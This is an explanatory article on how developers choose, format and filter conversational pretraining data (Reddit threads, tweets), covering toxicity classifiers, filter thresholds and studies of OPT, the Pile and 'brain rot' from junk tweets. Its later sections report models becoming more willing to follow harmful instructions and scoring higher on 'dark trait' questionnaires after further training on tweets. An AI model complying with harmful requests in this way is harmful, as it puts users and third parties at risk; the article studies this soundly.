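# Choosing and filtering conversational pretraining data as an alignment decision

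## What is conversational pretraining data, and why is choosing it an alignment decision?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next in a passage. It writes by repeating that step. Developers build the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its estimates fit a very large body of existing text. Pretraining is the first and longest round of this fitting. The text usually includes conversational corpora, which are collections of exchanges between people, such as forum threads, social media replies and chat logs.

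Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. By the time developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, it is already a capable predictor with habits learned from its pretraining text. Most people associate alignment with this later training, but choosing which conversations go into the pretraining text, and in what form, is also a choice about behaviour, whether or not the developer makes it with behaviour in mind. Outsiders often can't tell whether the developer did. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) observed in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that model builders who document their data procedures rarely explain why they chose them or what effect they had.

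### What prediction teaches

The units that a model predicts are tokens, typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each position in a training document the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then looks only at the probability of the token that really came next. For a document of N tokens, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁; θ)

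where xᵢ is the token at position i and θ stands for the parameters. With natural logarithms, a true next token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. After each batch of text the procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

This formula doesn't separate content from manner, so predicting a sneer correctly lowers the loss just as predicting a fact does. If a document contains a question about a boiler, followed by a reply that begins "Imagine owning a house and", predicting the rest takes some knowledge of boilers and a sense of how people on that forum treat a beginner. A model that fits conversation closely has therefore learned when people thank each other, how confidently they assert things they are unsure of, and what tends to follow an insult.

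A language model can learn to keep up a conversation in character from predicting text alone, without being trained specifically to do so. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) tested the largest of Meta's OPT models, which has 175 billion parameters, on ConvAI2, a set of chats between people playing assigned characters. The model had no training on dialogue tasks and was prompted only with alternating speaker labels. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (lower is better), was 10.8. BlenderBot 1, a chatbot finetuned for such dialogue, scored 10.2, and a 2.7-billion-parameter Reddit model without that finetuning scored 18.9. Reddit data can't explain all of OPT's performance, because OPT was far larger than both other models and was also trained on much other text.

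Developers can also change which tokens count. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, describes a variant of the loss that leaves out about 2% of tokens, so that the model is less prone to reproduce passages word for word:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here Gᵢ is 1 if a token counts and 0 if it does not, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. This method is meant to address copyright and privacy, but a developer could also weight a passage by how it reads. That would be one form of pretraining with feedback, in which a score for each piece of text changes how the model learns from it.

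### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their whole training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each step. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data, used another 100 billion, and a third stage used 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text. It has not yet been trained to be a polite assistant, though its training data may have included some examples of one.

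Post-training is all the training after that. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a reward signal makes the good ones more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

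Most deliberate safety training happens in post-training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a typical recipe. The developers collected unsafe prompts from public datasets, including requests for harmful content and known tricks for getting around a model's refusals, and balanced them with harmless prompts. They wrapped the unsafe prompts in instructions that steered the model towards a suitable refusal and, for prompts about self-harm, encouraged it to point the user to a helpline. They then screened the answers with a classifier and trained the model on those that passed. This process teaches the model how to respond to a request, but it is not designed to remove anything the model learned about the subject earlier.

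The token counts do not show that pretraining determines nearly all of a model's behavior. Ettinger and colleagues keep question-and-answer and chat examples out of pretraining partly because such data has a disproportionate effect on test results, which suggests that a well-chosen token late in training can have more effect than an ordinary one early on. The boundary between pretraining and finetuning is also blurred. Olmo 3 is trained on instruction data in midtraining, and Nemotron 3 Nano is trained on finetuning-style examples during pretraining. Modern base models are no longer pure imitations of the open web, so we can apply results from older ones to them only with some caution.

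### From a forum thread to training text

A thread is a tree, and a model reads a line. Somebody has to turn one into the other.

In an invented thread on a home-repair forum, a poster writes that her boiler keeps losing pressure and asks what to check. One member explains how to test the relief valve, and she replies that the valve was at fault and thanks him. Another member writes that people who cannot read a manual should not own a house. A third tells him to calm down, he answers with an insult, and two more people join in. The raw data consists of separate records, each with a post's text, its votes and a pointer to the post it answers. Following the pointers gives two branches below the question, a helpful one with two comments and a quarrel with five.

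For OPT, Zhang and colleagues kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which cut that part of the corpus by about 66%. In the boiler thread, this rule would keep the quarrel and discard the answer. That example was constructed to show the problem, and many long chains on Reddit are patient technical discussions. But selecting by length favors whatever keeps people replying, so the rule isn't neutral even though it involves no toxicity filter.

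Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, tested the conversion instead of assuming it. They tried three formats on Reddit data:

- every post and comment as a document of its own
- the comments of a thread joined into a dialogue, with the opening post kept separate
- the opening post and all its comments joined into one document

They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on each version, and separate posts gave the best results. They suspect that the artificial formatting needed to combine the posts in a thread hurt performance. This evidence comes from conversational data rather than general web text, but the models were small. The tests covered skills like question answering and common sense, and didn't measure how a model treats the person it is talking to.

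Soldaini and colleagues then dropped comments under 500 characters, opening posts under 400, anything over 40,000, and comments with fewer than three votes. They also removed posts that their authors had deleted or marked as adult, posts that moderators had taken down, and everything from 26,123 banned or explicit subforums. They set the vote threshold partly because low scores are more common on deeply nested comments and on material likely to start heated exchanges.

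These rules would remove the quarrel from the boiler thread, but also the thank-you. The advice about the valve would survive if the comment was long enough. The model would then train on a paragraph about boilers with no question before it and no reaction after it. OPT's rule preserves the back-and-forth of conversation, including the worst behavior in it, while Dolma's preserves mostly monologue. Both corpora contain "Reddit", so a reader can infer very little from that label about what the model learned from.

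### What developers have done with conversation

Some well-known models of the early 2020s relied on dialogue heavily. Longpre and colleagues compiled the make-up of their pretraining data, counting forums, social media and conversations as dialogue. These are the main general-purpose models for which they give a dialogue figure:

| Model | Developer | Dialogue share | Toxicity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
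| LaMDA | Google | 50% | classifier |
| PaLM | Google | 50% | none listed |
| GLaM | Google | 28% | none listed |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 5% | rules |
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 4.5% | none listed |
| LLaMA | Meta | 2% | none listed |

The table is historical, since the data behind these models ends in 2020 or 2021. It also understates the amount of conversation, because it counts forum pages collected by web crawlers as web text. For example, GPT-3 has no dialogue entry, but 82% of its data came from the web. A small percentage can also be a large amount of text. Reddit supplies only 2.9% of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, but those 89 billion tokens are about half the size of OPT's entire corpus of 180 billion.

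Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 disclosed little or nothing about their data. Claims about recent practice must therefore rely on open models, which illustrate most of the options a developer has.

**One option is to leave it out.** The pretraining mix of Olmo 3 has no separate social-media source. Web pages make up 76% of it, and academic documents, code and mathematics make up most of the rest. Apertus lists no such source either, although its code data includes GitHub issues, which are discussions among programmers. Site owners can also have their pages excluded. The Apertus developers checked which large websites had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025 and deleted those sites' pages from every earlier year as well, which removed about 8% of the English tokens. If a large forum opted out today, a corpus built this way would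 exclude its pages back to 2013.

NVIDIA still uses Reddit data. Nemotron 3 Nano and its much larger successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), both have a data category that combines Reddit with two other collections. The written descriptions don't give a separate share for Reddit. Nano's model card, *nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b* (2025), lists the source of the Reddit data as the Pushshift archive, which also supplied OPT and Dolma. The card also lists LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

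A toxicity filter removes text that a rule or classifier scores as toxic. The Apertus developers trained classifiers for nine languages and dropped the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. They exempted code, mathematics and datasets already selected for educational value. The October 2026 successor uses the same filters (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The fixed percentage is an odd rule because it removes the same share of documents from each language, regardless of how much of that language's web text is toxic.

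Filters for "quality" also shape manners, though less visibly. To rank web pages, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier whose examples of good text included ELI5 (questions and long answers from a Reddit forum) and two collections of chatbot conversations. A page scores well if it resembles a helpful answer, so the classifier selects for tone as well as information, even though the stated aim was better performance.

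In conditional training, the developer keeps the text and **labels it** as good or bad, so that the model learns both kinds and can be prompted for the good kind later. None of the open models above is reported to have been trained this way on conversation.

Developers can also rewrite conversational data before training on it. Olmo 3 includes Reddit data in this form. Ettinger and colleagues selected academically relevant subforums and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to turn pairs of posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of midtraining. The questions retain the posters' knowledge without the way they spoke to one another. In a trial run, training on a 10-billion-token mix in which half the tokens came from these questions raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 3 points over web text alone. Rewriting is also used on a much larger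 scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text made by rephrasing. Both projects used rewriting to improve capability, and neither result shows whether a model trained on rewritten text behaves better.

### Knowing about a harm and doing it

A model can recognize toxic language without producing it, just as a good content moderator knows hundreds of slurs and uses none of them. Saying that a dataset makes a model "more toxic" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that the model recognizes more toxic language or that it produces more.

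Knowledge here means what a model can do with a harm when a task calls for it, such as recognising a veiled insult or explaining how a scam works. Tendency means what the model produces across ordinary prompts when nobody has asked for harm. In the formula above, both are next-token probabilities, but in different contexts. The context for knowledge might be a question about whether a comment is hateful, while the context for tendency might be an argument awaiting its next reply. Training can change the model's tendency and leave its knowledge mostly intact, but this isn't guaranteed because both depend on the same parameters.

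Longpre and colleagues measured toxic generation and toxicity identification separately. To measure generation, they gave models prompts likely to draw out slurs or stereotypes about gender, race and religion, and counted how many continuations a classifier scored as highly toxic. To measure identification, they finetuned each model on labelled examples of offensive text and tested it on new ones. Every model got the same finetuning, so systematic differences in identification had to come from pretraining. Their models had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from general web text and a mixed collection, so applying the results to conversational data in particular is an extrapolation.

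OPT provides more direct but weaker evidence about social media. Zhang and colleagues asked it whether English statements were racist or sexist, and compared it with Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to customers. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hateful statements a model catches with the share of statements it flags that are hateful. With no examples in the prompt, OPT scored 0.667 and Davinci 0.628. With a few examples, and "neither" allowed as an answer, OPT scored 0.812 and Davinci 0.672. The researchers speculate that unmoderated social-media discussion in the training data helped OPT, but they also suspect that safety controls on OpenAI's service may have held Davinci back, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. OPT also favoured stereotyped sentences more than Davinci in most categories of a bias test.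 This would be expected if the same discussions taught OPT both to recognise hateful statements and to favour stereotypes, but the two models differ in too many ways for the results to demonstrate it.

Much of the argument over filtering depends on whether developers can easily separate a model's knowledge of harmful content from its tendency to produce it. If they can, they may keep abusive conversations for what they teach and correct the model's behaviour afterwards. If they cannot, every improvement in recognising abuse also makes the model more likely to produce it. The answer may differ between harms. With insults, the tendency is the problem and the knowledge is mostly useful. With instructions for making a weapon, the knowledge itself is hazardous, because a user may extract it from a polite model.

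### How researchers measure toxicity

Toxicity here means rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language, and in practice it is measured by a classifier's score. For years that classifier has usually been Perspective API, an online service that, according to its *Research* page, came out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. People read comments from online forums and marked those they found obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to an identity group, and the classifier learned to predict their judgements. Its score, from 0 to 1, is for how likely the text is to be toxic, not how severe it is, so a mild but obvious insult can score higher than a vicious remark in polite words.

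The user chooses the cut-off. Perspective's documentation suggests values from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the purpose, and Longpre and colleagues built filters at five thresholds between 0.3 and 0.95. In their paper, "toxic" describes a document that triggers the classifier, whatever a human reader would think of it. Projects also define toxicity differently. The training labels for Apertus cover bias over race, gender, religion and ability, plus violence and abuse, and a score above zero on any of these counted as toxic. The percentages of data removed by different projects' filters are therefore not comparable.

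Detoxify is the common open-source alternative to Perspective, a set of classifiers that Unitary trained on comment data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Anyone can run it on their own machine, which matters when there are billions of documents to score. It was trained on the same family of labels as Perspective, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Two benchmarks recur in the research. RealToxicityPrompts contains excerpts from web text with Perspective toxicity scores. A model continues an excerpt and a classifier scores the continuation, so the benchmark measures the model's tendency to produce toxic text. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless, mostly without slurs or swearing. Longpre and colleagues use it to test how well models identify toxic text. Other researchers use its statements as prompts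 and score what the model writes next, so a ToxiGen result can measure either knowledge or tendency, depending on how the benchmark was used.

Using the same classifier to filter the training data and then score the model's output is somewhat circular, because a good score may partly mean that the model has learned to avoid what that classifier detects. Longpre and colleagues, among others, used Perspective for both.

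Soon nobody will be able to repeat those measurements exactly. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson about measurement infrastructure. Readers can still use the scores in an older paper to compare that paper's models, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for models trained after the shutdown.

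## What does training on social-media conversation do to a model?

Researchers have studied this in different ways. Some compared finished models whose training data happened to differ, which can suggest a cause but can't isolate one because too much else differs. Some removed the social sources from a corpus and trained again, which isolates the effect of those sources, but only at the quantity the corpus happened to contain. Others trained finished models further on tweets, which lets the experimenter choose the amount, but puts the tweets after safety training, the reverse of the usual order.

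### OPT and the Reddit explanation

Reddit threads were a primary source of OPT's pretraining data, and OPT's output was more toxic than that of GPT-3 Davinci or Google's PaLM when given the same kinds of prompts. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled 25 continuations of each, all 20 tokens long. They averaged the toxicity scores of the continuations and grouped the results by how toxic the prompt was. All three models produced more toxic text as the prompts became more toxic.

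Zhang and colleagues again suspected that the unmoderated social-media text had exposed OPT to more toxic language, making it both more likely to produce such language and better at detecting it. But they reported no version of OPT trained without Reddit to test this explanation.

PaLM came out less toxic than OPT, even though half of its data was dialogue and Longpre and colleagues list no toxicity filter for it. This result fits poorly with the idea that toxicity simply rises with the amount of unfiltered conversation in the data, which would have made PaLM a strong candidate for the most toxic of the three models.

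The explanation could still hold in a narrower form. Perhaps PaLM's conversations were milder. Some may have been in other languages (22% of PaLM's data was neither English nor code), while the benchmark is mostly English. OPT's rule of keeping the longest chain in each thread may have favoured arguments, as it did in the boiler example. Outsiders also had no access to PaLM, so Zhang and colleagues probably compared OPT's results with scores that Google had computed earlier, and the scoring service may have changed in between. Any of these could explain the gap, and a comparison of three models that differ in size, data and developer can't show which does. It does show that the share of dialogue in a model's training data is a poor guide to the model's toxicity.

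OPT's results on bias are also mixed. It favoured stereotyped sentences more than Davinci did on one test, but slightly less on StereoSet, which measures the same tendency (59.9 against 60.8).

The same paper has better evidence about conversation from two smaller models, BlenderBot 1 and a Reddit-trained counterpart that wasn't finetuned on curated dialogue. Zhang and colleagues tested both on conversations at four levels of sensitivity and scored how unsafe the replies were. On harmless topics, the Reddit model scored 0.300 and BlenderBot 1 scored 0.028. In adversarial conversations, they scored 0.439 and 0.194, respectively. The finetuning is the main difference between the two models, so the gap suggests that it can remove much of what a model learns from Reddit. OPT, which had no such finetuning, did well on harmless topics (0.033) but had the worst score of all the models on unsafe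 ones (0.567).

### Taking the social sources out of the Pile

Longpre and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that OPT lacks. They started from the Pile, an open 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources, and sorted the sources into nine groups. For each group they trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter model on everything else, then compared it with a model trained on the whole collection. These are the changes for five of the groups:

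| Group removed | Share of data removed | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |

It doesn't follow that social text hardly affects behaviour, even if the results suggest this at face value. They also suggest that books do more than forums to make a model toxic, which is plausible because Longpre and colleagues found more profanity and sexual content in the Pile's books than in its other sources.

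The averages combine changes in opposite directions. Without the social group, toxic generation fell from 88.9 to 85.4 on toxic prompts and rose from 45.4 to 47.2 on non-toxic ones. Question answering got 3.7 points worse on web questions and 3.5 points better on academic ones. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so it is unclear which of these changes would recur in a second run. Toxic generation shifted by 4.2 points when Wikipedia was removed, so either a 2% slice of the data can have that much effect or shifts of that size happen by chance. In both cases, a change of 0.4 is weak evidence that social text has no effect.

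The social group is also narrower than its name suggests. It doesn't include the Reddit archive that OPT was trained on, which Zhang and colleagues added to their selection from the Pile as a separate source. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) puts social and user-generated text at about 17% of the Pile. If that figure is roughly right, removing the social group left more than nine tenths of such text in the training data.

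Based on the ablation, a developer who drops a small share of social-media data from a mixed corpus should expect little change in these averages, at least for a model of this size. This may not hold when conversation makes up a large part of the corpus, because an effect too small to see at 1.2% could still be large at PaLM's 50%.

### Tweets fed to finished models

Xing and colleagues did the reverse and added social-media text. They wanted to know whether language models suffer something like "brain rot," a popular name for what trivial online content supposedly does to human attention. They took models that had already gone through pretraining and post-training and trained them further on next-token prediction on tweets, which is called continual pretraining.

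Xing and colleagues drew their training samples from one million public posts from 2021 to 2023. The samples were single tweets rather than threads, so the study is evidence about social-media text and only indirectly about conversation. They defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk tweet had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined, while a control tweet had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the semantic definition, GPT-4o mini labeled conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and flaunted lifestyles as junk, and accurate, thoughtful or educational tweets as control. Its labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

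Only about one tweet in a hundred is longer than 100 tokens, which limited each engagement condition to about 1.2 million tokens. Longpre and colleagues trained their models on about 185 billion tokens, so removing the social data from one of them took out around 2 billion. The tweets had such a large effect partly because the models trained on them last, with no other data mixed in, and went through them three times.

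The experiment used Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. After training on the tweets, every model received the same short instruction tuning on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of requests and answers. Xing and colleagues then tested reasoning on school science questions (ARC), use of information in long texts (RULER), compliance with harmful instructions (HH-RLHF and AdvBench) and answers to a personality questionnaire (TRAIT).

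To sum up four models in one number they used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two group averages by the spread of the scores:

g = J × (M_junk − M_control) / s

Here M_junk and M_control are the average scores of the two groups, s is the pooled standard deviation across models, and J is a correction for small samples, about 0.87 for two groups of four. Both kinds of junk produced effects larger than 0.3 on reasoning and long texts, where 0.3 is small by convention. But s depends heavily on which four models the researchers chose, and these range from very weak to fairly strong, so the scores of individual models are easier to interpret.

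Xing and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B most closely, varying the share of junk in the training mix. The reasoning scores below are for the harder science questions, with the model prompted to think step by step.

| Share of junk tweets | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, engagement definition | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Reasoning, semantic definition | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
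| Long texts, engagement definition | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| AdvBench risk, engagement definition | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| HH-RLHF risk, engagement definition | 63.4 | 61.6 | 68.0 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

These are the revised figures. The original version reported a fall in reasoning from 74.9 to 57.2, and Xing, Hong and colleagues' project page, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), still shows those numbers. The score at 0% junk changed because the researchers later redefined control tweets. They also softened their main claim, from calling data quality a causal driver of the decline on the project page to saying in the revised abstract that the social effects of data "could be" one.

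Reasoning scores fell most steeply at the highest proportions of junk. They dropped 2.8 points as junk rose from none to half of the data, and 6.9 points as it rose from 80% to 100%. Under the semantic definition of junk, scores did not fall until all the tweets were junk. A developer who updates a model on a mixed feed is unlikely to be using data that is nearly all junk.

The model gave 74.8% of its wrong answers without any working, according to GPT-4o mini's classification. One might expect this after training on millions of tokens of short, confident remarks, but shortness doesn't fully explain it. When Xing and colleagues selected junk tweets by length alone, accuracy was 65.7% instead of 57.3%, and only 29.8% of the errors had no working. Popularity alone damaged reasoning more than length alone did, while length mattered more for handling long texts. They don't know why popularity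 matters when the model never sees the number of likes. Presumably the text of popular tweets differs in some way.

Some models were much more sensitive than others. After training on pure engagement junk, Llama 3 8B scored 20 points lower than before on the questions with step-by-step prompting. The smallest Qwen model dropped 11.9 points, the 7-billion-parameter one 4.6, and the 4-billion-parameter one, a newer reasoning model, 3.5. Model size doesn't explain this order. Without step-by-step prompting, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 57.8 to 52.7 on the same questions, close to the 5.9-point drop of the 8-billion-parameter model. Xing and colleagues report no control run for the 70-billion-parameter model, so some of its drop may come from further training of any kind.

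The size of the "brain rot" effect depended heavily on the learning rate as well as on what the tweets contained. The learning rate sets how far each batch of text shifts the parameters. At a tenth of the standard rate, the gap between junk and control on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, though the model also learned the tweets less well. At ten times the standard rate, even the control tweets cut the model's long-text score from 93.9 to 40.3.

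### Junk tweets, ordinary tweets and web text

The junk and control texts in the main experiment were both tweets, so the results only compare one kind of tweet with another. A developer deciding whether to include Twitter at all needs a comparison between tweets and other text. Xing and colleagues made that comparison in the revised study by training Llama 3 8B on the same quantity of randomly chosen tweets and, separately, of C4, a cleaned crawl of the general web.

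| Llama 3 8B | Before | Control tweets | Web text | Random tweets | Junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| HH-RLHF risk | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 70.8 |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 75.2 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Xing and colleagues stress that random tweets did worse than the control tweets, which suggests that the harm isn't confined to an extreme selection. To judge social media against other text, though, the relevant comparison is between random tweets and web text. On step-by-step reasoning, random tweets did about as much harm as the same amount of ordinary web text, and both did more harm than the control tweets, which were long and had no likes.

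Training on random tweets gave clearly worse results on long texts, by 13.9 points. Half the tweets in the collection have fewer than 30 tokens, so they give a model little practice at connecting distant parts of a document, and the gap may have more to do with the tweets' length than with what they say. If so, training on forum threads may not have the same effect. Xing and colleagues similarly note that Reddit organises discussion into threads with longer arguments and explanations, and they warn against assuming that data from every platform does the same damage.

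The safety scores also favour web text, by 5.0 points on HH-RLHF and 7.9 on AdvBench. This is the closest the study comes to a direct answer about social media and safety, but it rests on one small model, and the differences look less solid alongside the other safety results.

### Safety and personality scores

About half of the damage to safety came from further training itself. Training on pure junk raised the AdvBench risk score of Llama 3 8B by 27.4 points, while training on web text alone raised it by 13.8. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research that found even harmless finetuning can undo safety training. The tweets and web pages came after Meta's safety training, and the brief instruction tuning that followed them was not designed to restore its effects. Developers normally train a model on conversational data first and train refusals afterward, and these scores can't show how a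 model would turn out in that order.

The content of the tweets mattered surprisingly little under the semantic definition. Tweets that GPT-4o mini had judged accurate and thoughtful left the model with an AdvBench risk of 83.8, compared with 84.4 for clickbait and conspiracy theories. Length seems to have mattered more, with short tweets leading to a risk of 89.8 and long ones 61.2. Popularity made a smaller difference (71.2 for popular tweets and 64.8 for ignored ones), and a toxicity filter would address neither length nor popularity.

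The scores for mixtures are hard to trust. In the first version of the study, AdvBench risk rose from 77.6 with no junk to 91.6 at 20% junk, fell to 80.2 at 50%, and rose again to 88.8 at 100%. On HH-RLHF, the 50% model scored 45.8, which was safer than the original model before training on any tweets. The pattern is much more regular with the redefined control tweets, as the earlier table shows. But the AdvBench score for the 20% mixture fell from 91.6 to 68.6 between the two versions. That 23-point drop is larger than the revised gap between pure control and pure junk, and the reported change was in which long tweets made up the harmless part of the mix. Either the benchmark is very sensitive to incidental features of the training text, or results vary a lot between repeated runs. Repeating each condition with several random samples of tweets would help distinguish these explanations.

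The personality results, labeled "dark traits", need even more caution. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score on the questionnaire rose from 2.2 before the tweets to 75.7 after pure junk. But it also rose to 39.7 after the control tweets, which was higher than the 29.4 it reached when half the mix was junk. The other models showed no comparable rise. Psychopathy went from 0.5 to 1.1 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 9.5 to 12.2 in the smallest model, and from 21.5 down to 2.1 in the 4-billion-parameter one. The questionnaire is multiple choice, so it records which answers a model picks about itself, not how the model treats a user.

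Junk tweets scored higher than control tweets on automatic measures of toxicity, insult, anger and self-reference, and Xing and colleagues suggest that these features may help to explain the personality scores. Under the semantic definition, average toxicity was 0.054 for junk and 0.017 for control on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the junk was mostly not abusive. Xing and colleagues also did not measure how often the models themselves produced toxic text. Their study therefore can't confirm or refute what Zhang and colleagues suspected about OPT, or show whether hostile exchanges in particular teach hostility.

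### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues tried to undo the damage to Llama 3 8B without retraining it. They gave it a list of the faults in its reasoning and asked it to answer again. When the model criticised its own answers, it skipped fewer steps but made more errors overall. When GPT-4o mini wrote the criticism, the rate of skipped reasoning returned to about its original level after six rounds. This gives some support to the idea that the model had partly lost a habit rather than an ability. But GPT-4o mini also corrected facts and logic, so some of the recovered performance came from the stronger model.

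Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the models with more training. In one approach, they raised the number of Alpaca instruction-tuning examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data. In the other, they trained the model on up to 1.2 million tokens of control tweets before the usual instruction tuning. The extra instruction tuning worked better, but the best repaired models still trailed the original by 17.3 points on step-by-step reasoning (down from 20), 9 on long texts (down from 22.9) and 17.4 on AdvBench (down from 27.4). The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply internalised.

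The original model is a demanding standard, though, since even the version trained on ordinary web pages fell short of it on all three measures. A fairer test of persistence gives the junk and control models identical instruction tuning and checks how much of the difference between them remains. The study includes this comparison, using the standard 5,000 examples. Instruction tuning restored much of the model's ability to follow a task and look things up, and the gap on long texts shrank from 51 points to 19. On the harder science questions, answered without step-by-step prompting, the gap widened slightly from 5.2 points to 7.1.

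Xing and colleagues did not test how well safety training would have restored the safety scores. More training on Alpaca is an odd remedy for a model that has become too willing to help with harmful requests, because Alpaca teaches a model to be responsive to general requests. A developer would normally use preference training or examples of refusals for that problem, and the study tried neither.

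## How are conversations filtered, and does filtering make a chatbot safe?

Further training only partly repaired the damage in the tweet experiments, so developers have reason to keep harmful conversation out of the training data. Their filters range from lists of banned words to methods that trace a model's behaviour back to single tokens. A separate question is whether the resulting chatbot behaves well when a user tries to provoke it, and the main experiments on this date from 2020 to 2022.

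### Word lists, banned forums and banned authors

The simplest filter deletes any text that contains a listed word. The makers of C4, the cleaned web crawl, used a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a list also removes harmless uses of the same words.

Removing threads that contain listed offensive phrases from training data can reduce a chatbot's swearing without stopping it from insulting people. The developers of DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit comment threads, filtered its data this way. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each reply to 2,000 Reddit threads and asked crowdworkers to judge the results. The crowdworkers found 179 of DialoGPT's replies offensive, but only six of those (about 3%) contained profanity, compared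 with about 40% of GPT-3's offensive replies and 66% of those by Reddit users.

Word lists do little better when applied to the output. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) stopped BlenderBot 1 from using listed words in its replies. A safety classifier flagged 10.0% of its replies to Reddit conversations without the block, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another. The model wrote most of its unsafe replies using permitted words.

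A developer can also exclude whole sources, as Dolma's developers did with 26,123 subforums. This takes little work, but it treats every post in a forum the same way. Xu, Ju and colleagues tried excluding authors instead. They dropped everything a Reddit user had written if a safety classifier flagged more than 12% of that user's posts, which removed 70% of the training data. Filtering each exchange separately removed 30% and worked better. The classifier flagged 5.8% of the resulting model's replies, compared with 11.1% under the author rule and 15.9% with no filter. The researchers attribute this to the many people who are abusive now and then, but not often enough for an author rule to exclude them.

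### Classifiers and thresholds

How well a classifier works as a filter depends heavily on how rare toxic text is. Suppose 5% of the 1,000,000 threads in a corpus are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of the toxic threads and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 45,000 | 47,500 | 92,500 |
| Kept | 5,000 | 902,500 | 907,500 |

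The filter cuts the toxic share of the corpus from 5% to 0.55%, which is a good result. But only 48.6% of what it removes is toxic. In general, that percentage is

toxic share of removed text = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where p is the toxic share of the corpus, r the share of toxic text that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless text that it wrongly flags. On a test set that is half toxic, the same classifier would be right about 94.7% of the texts it flagged. In a corpus that is 0.6% toxic, it would be right about 9.8% of them. The 5,000 toxic threads that remain aren't a random sample either. They are the ones this classifier has trouble recognising, so running it again would not help much.

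Perspective API's scores have this problem because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them against a set that was half toxic and half not. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in such a set, it means only about an 11% chance in a corpus that is 5% toxic, assuming that toxic text looks the same in both and so does non-toxic text.

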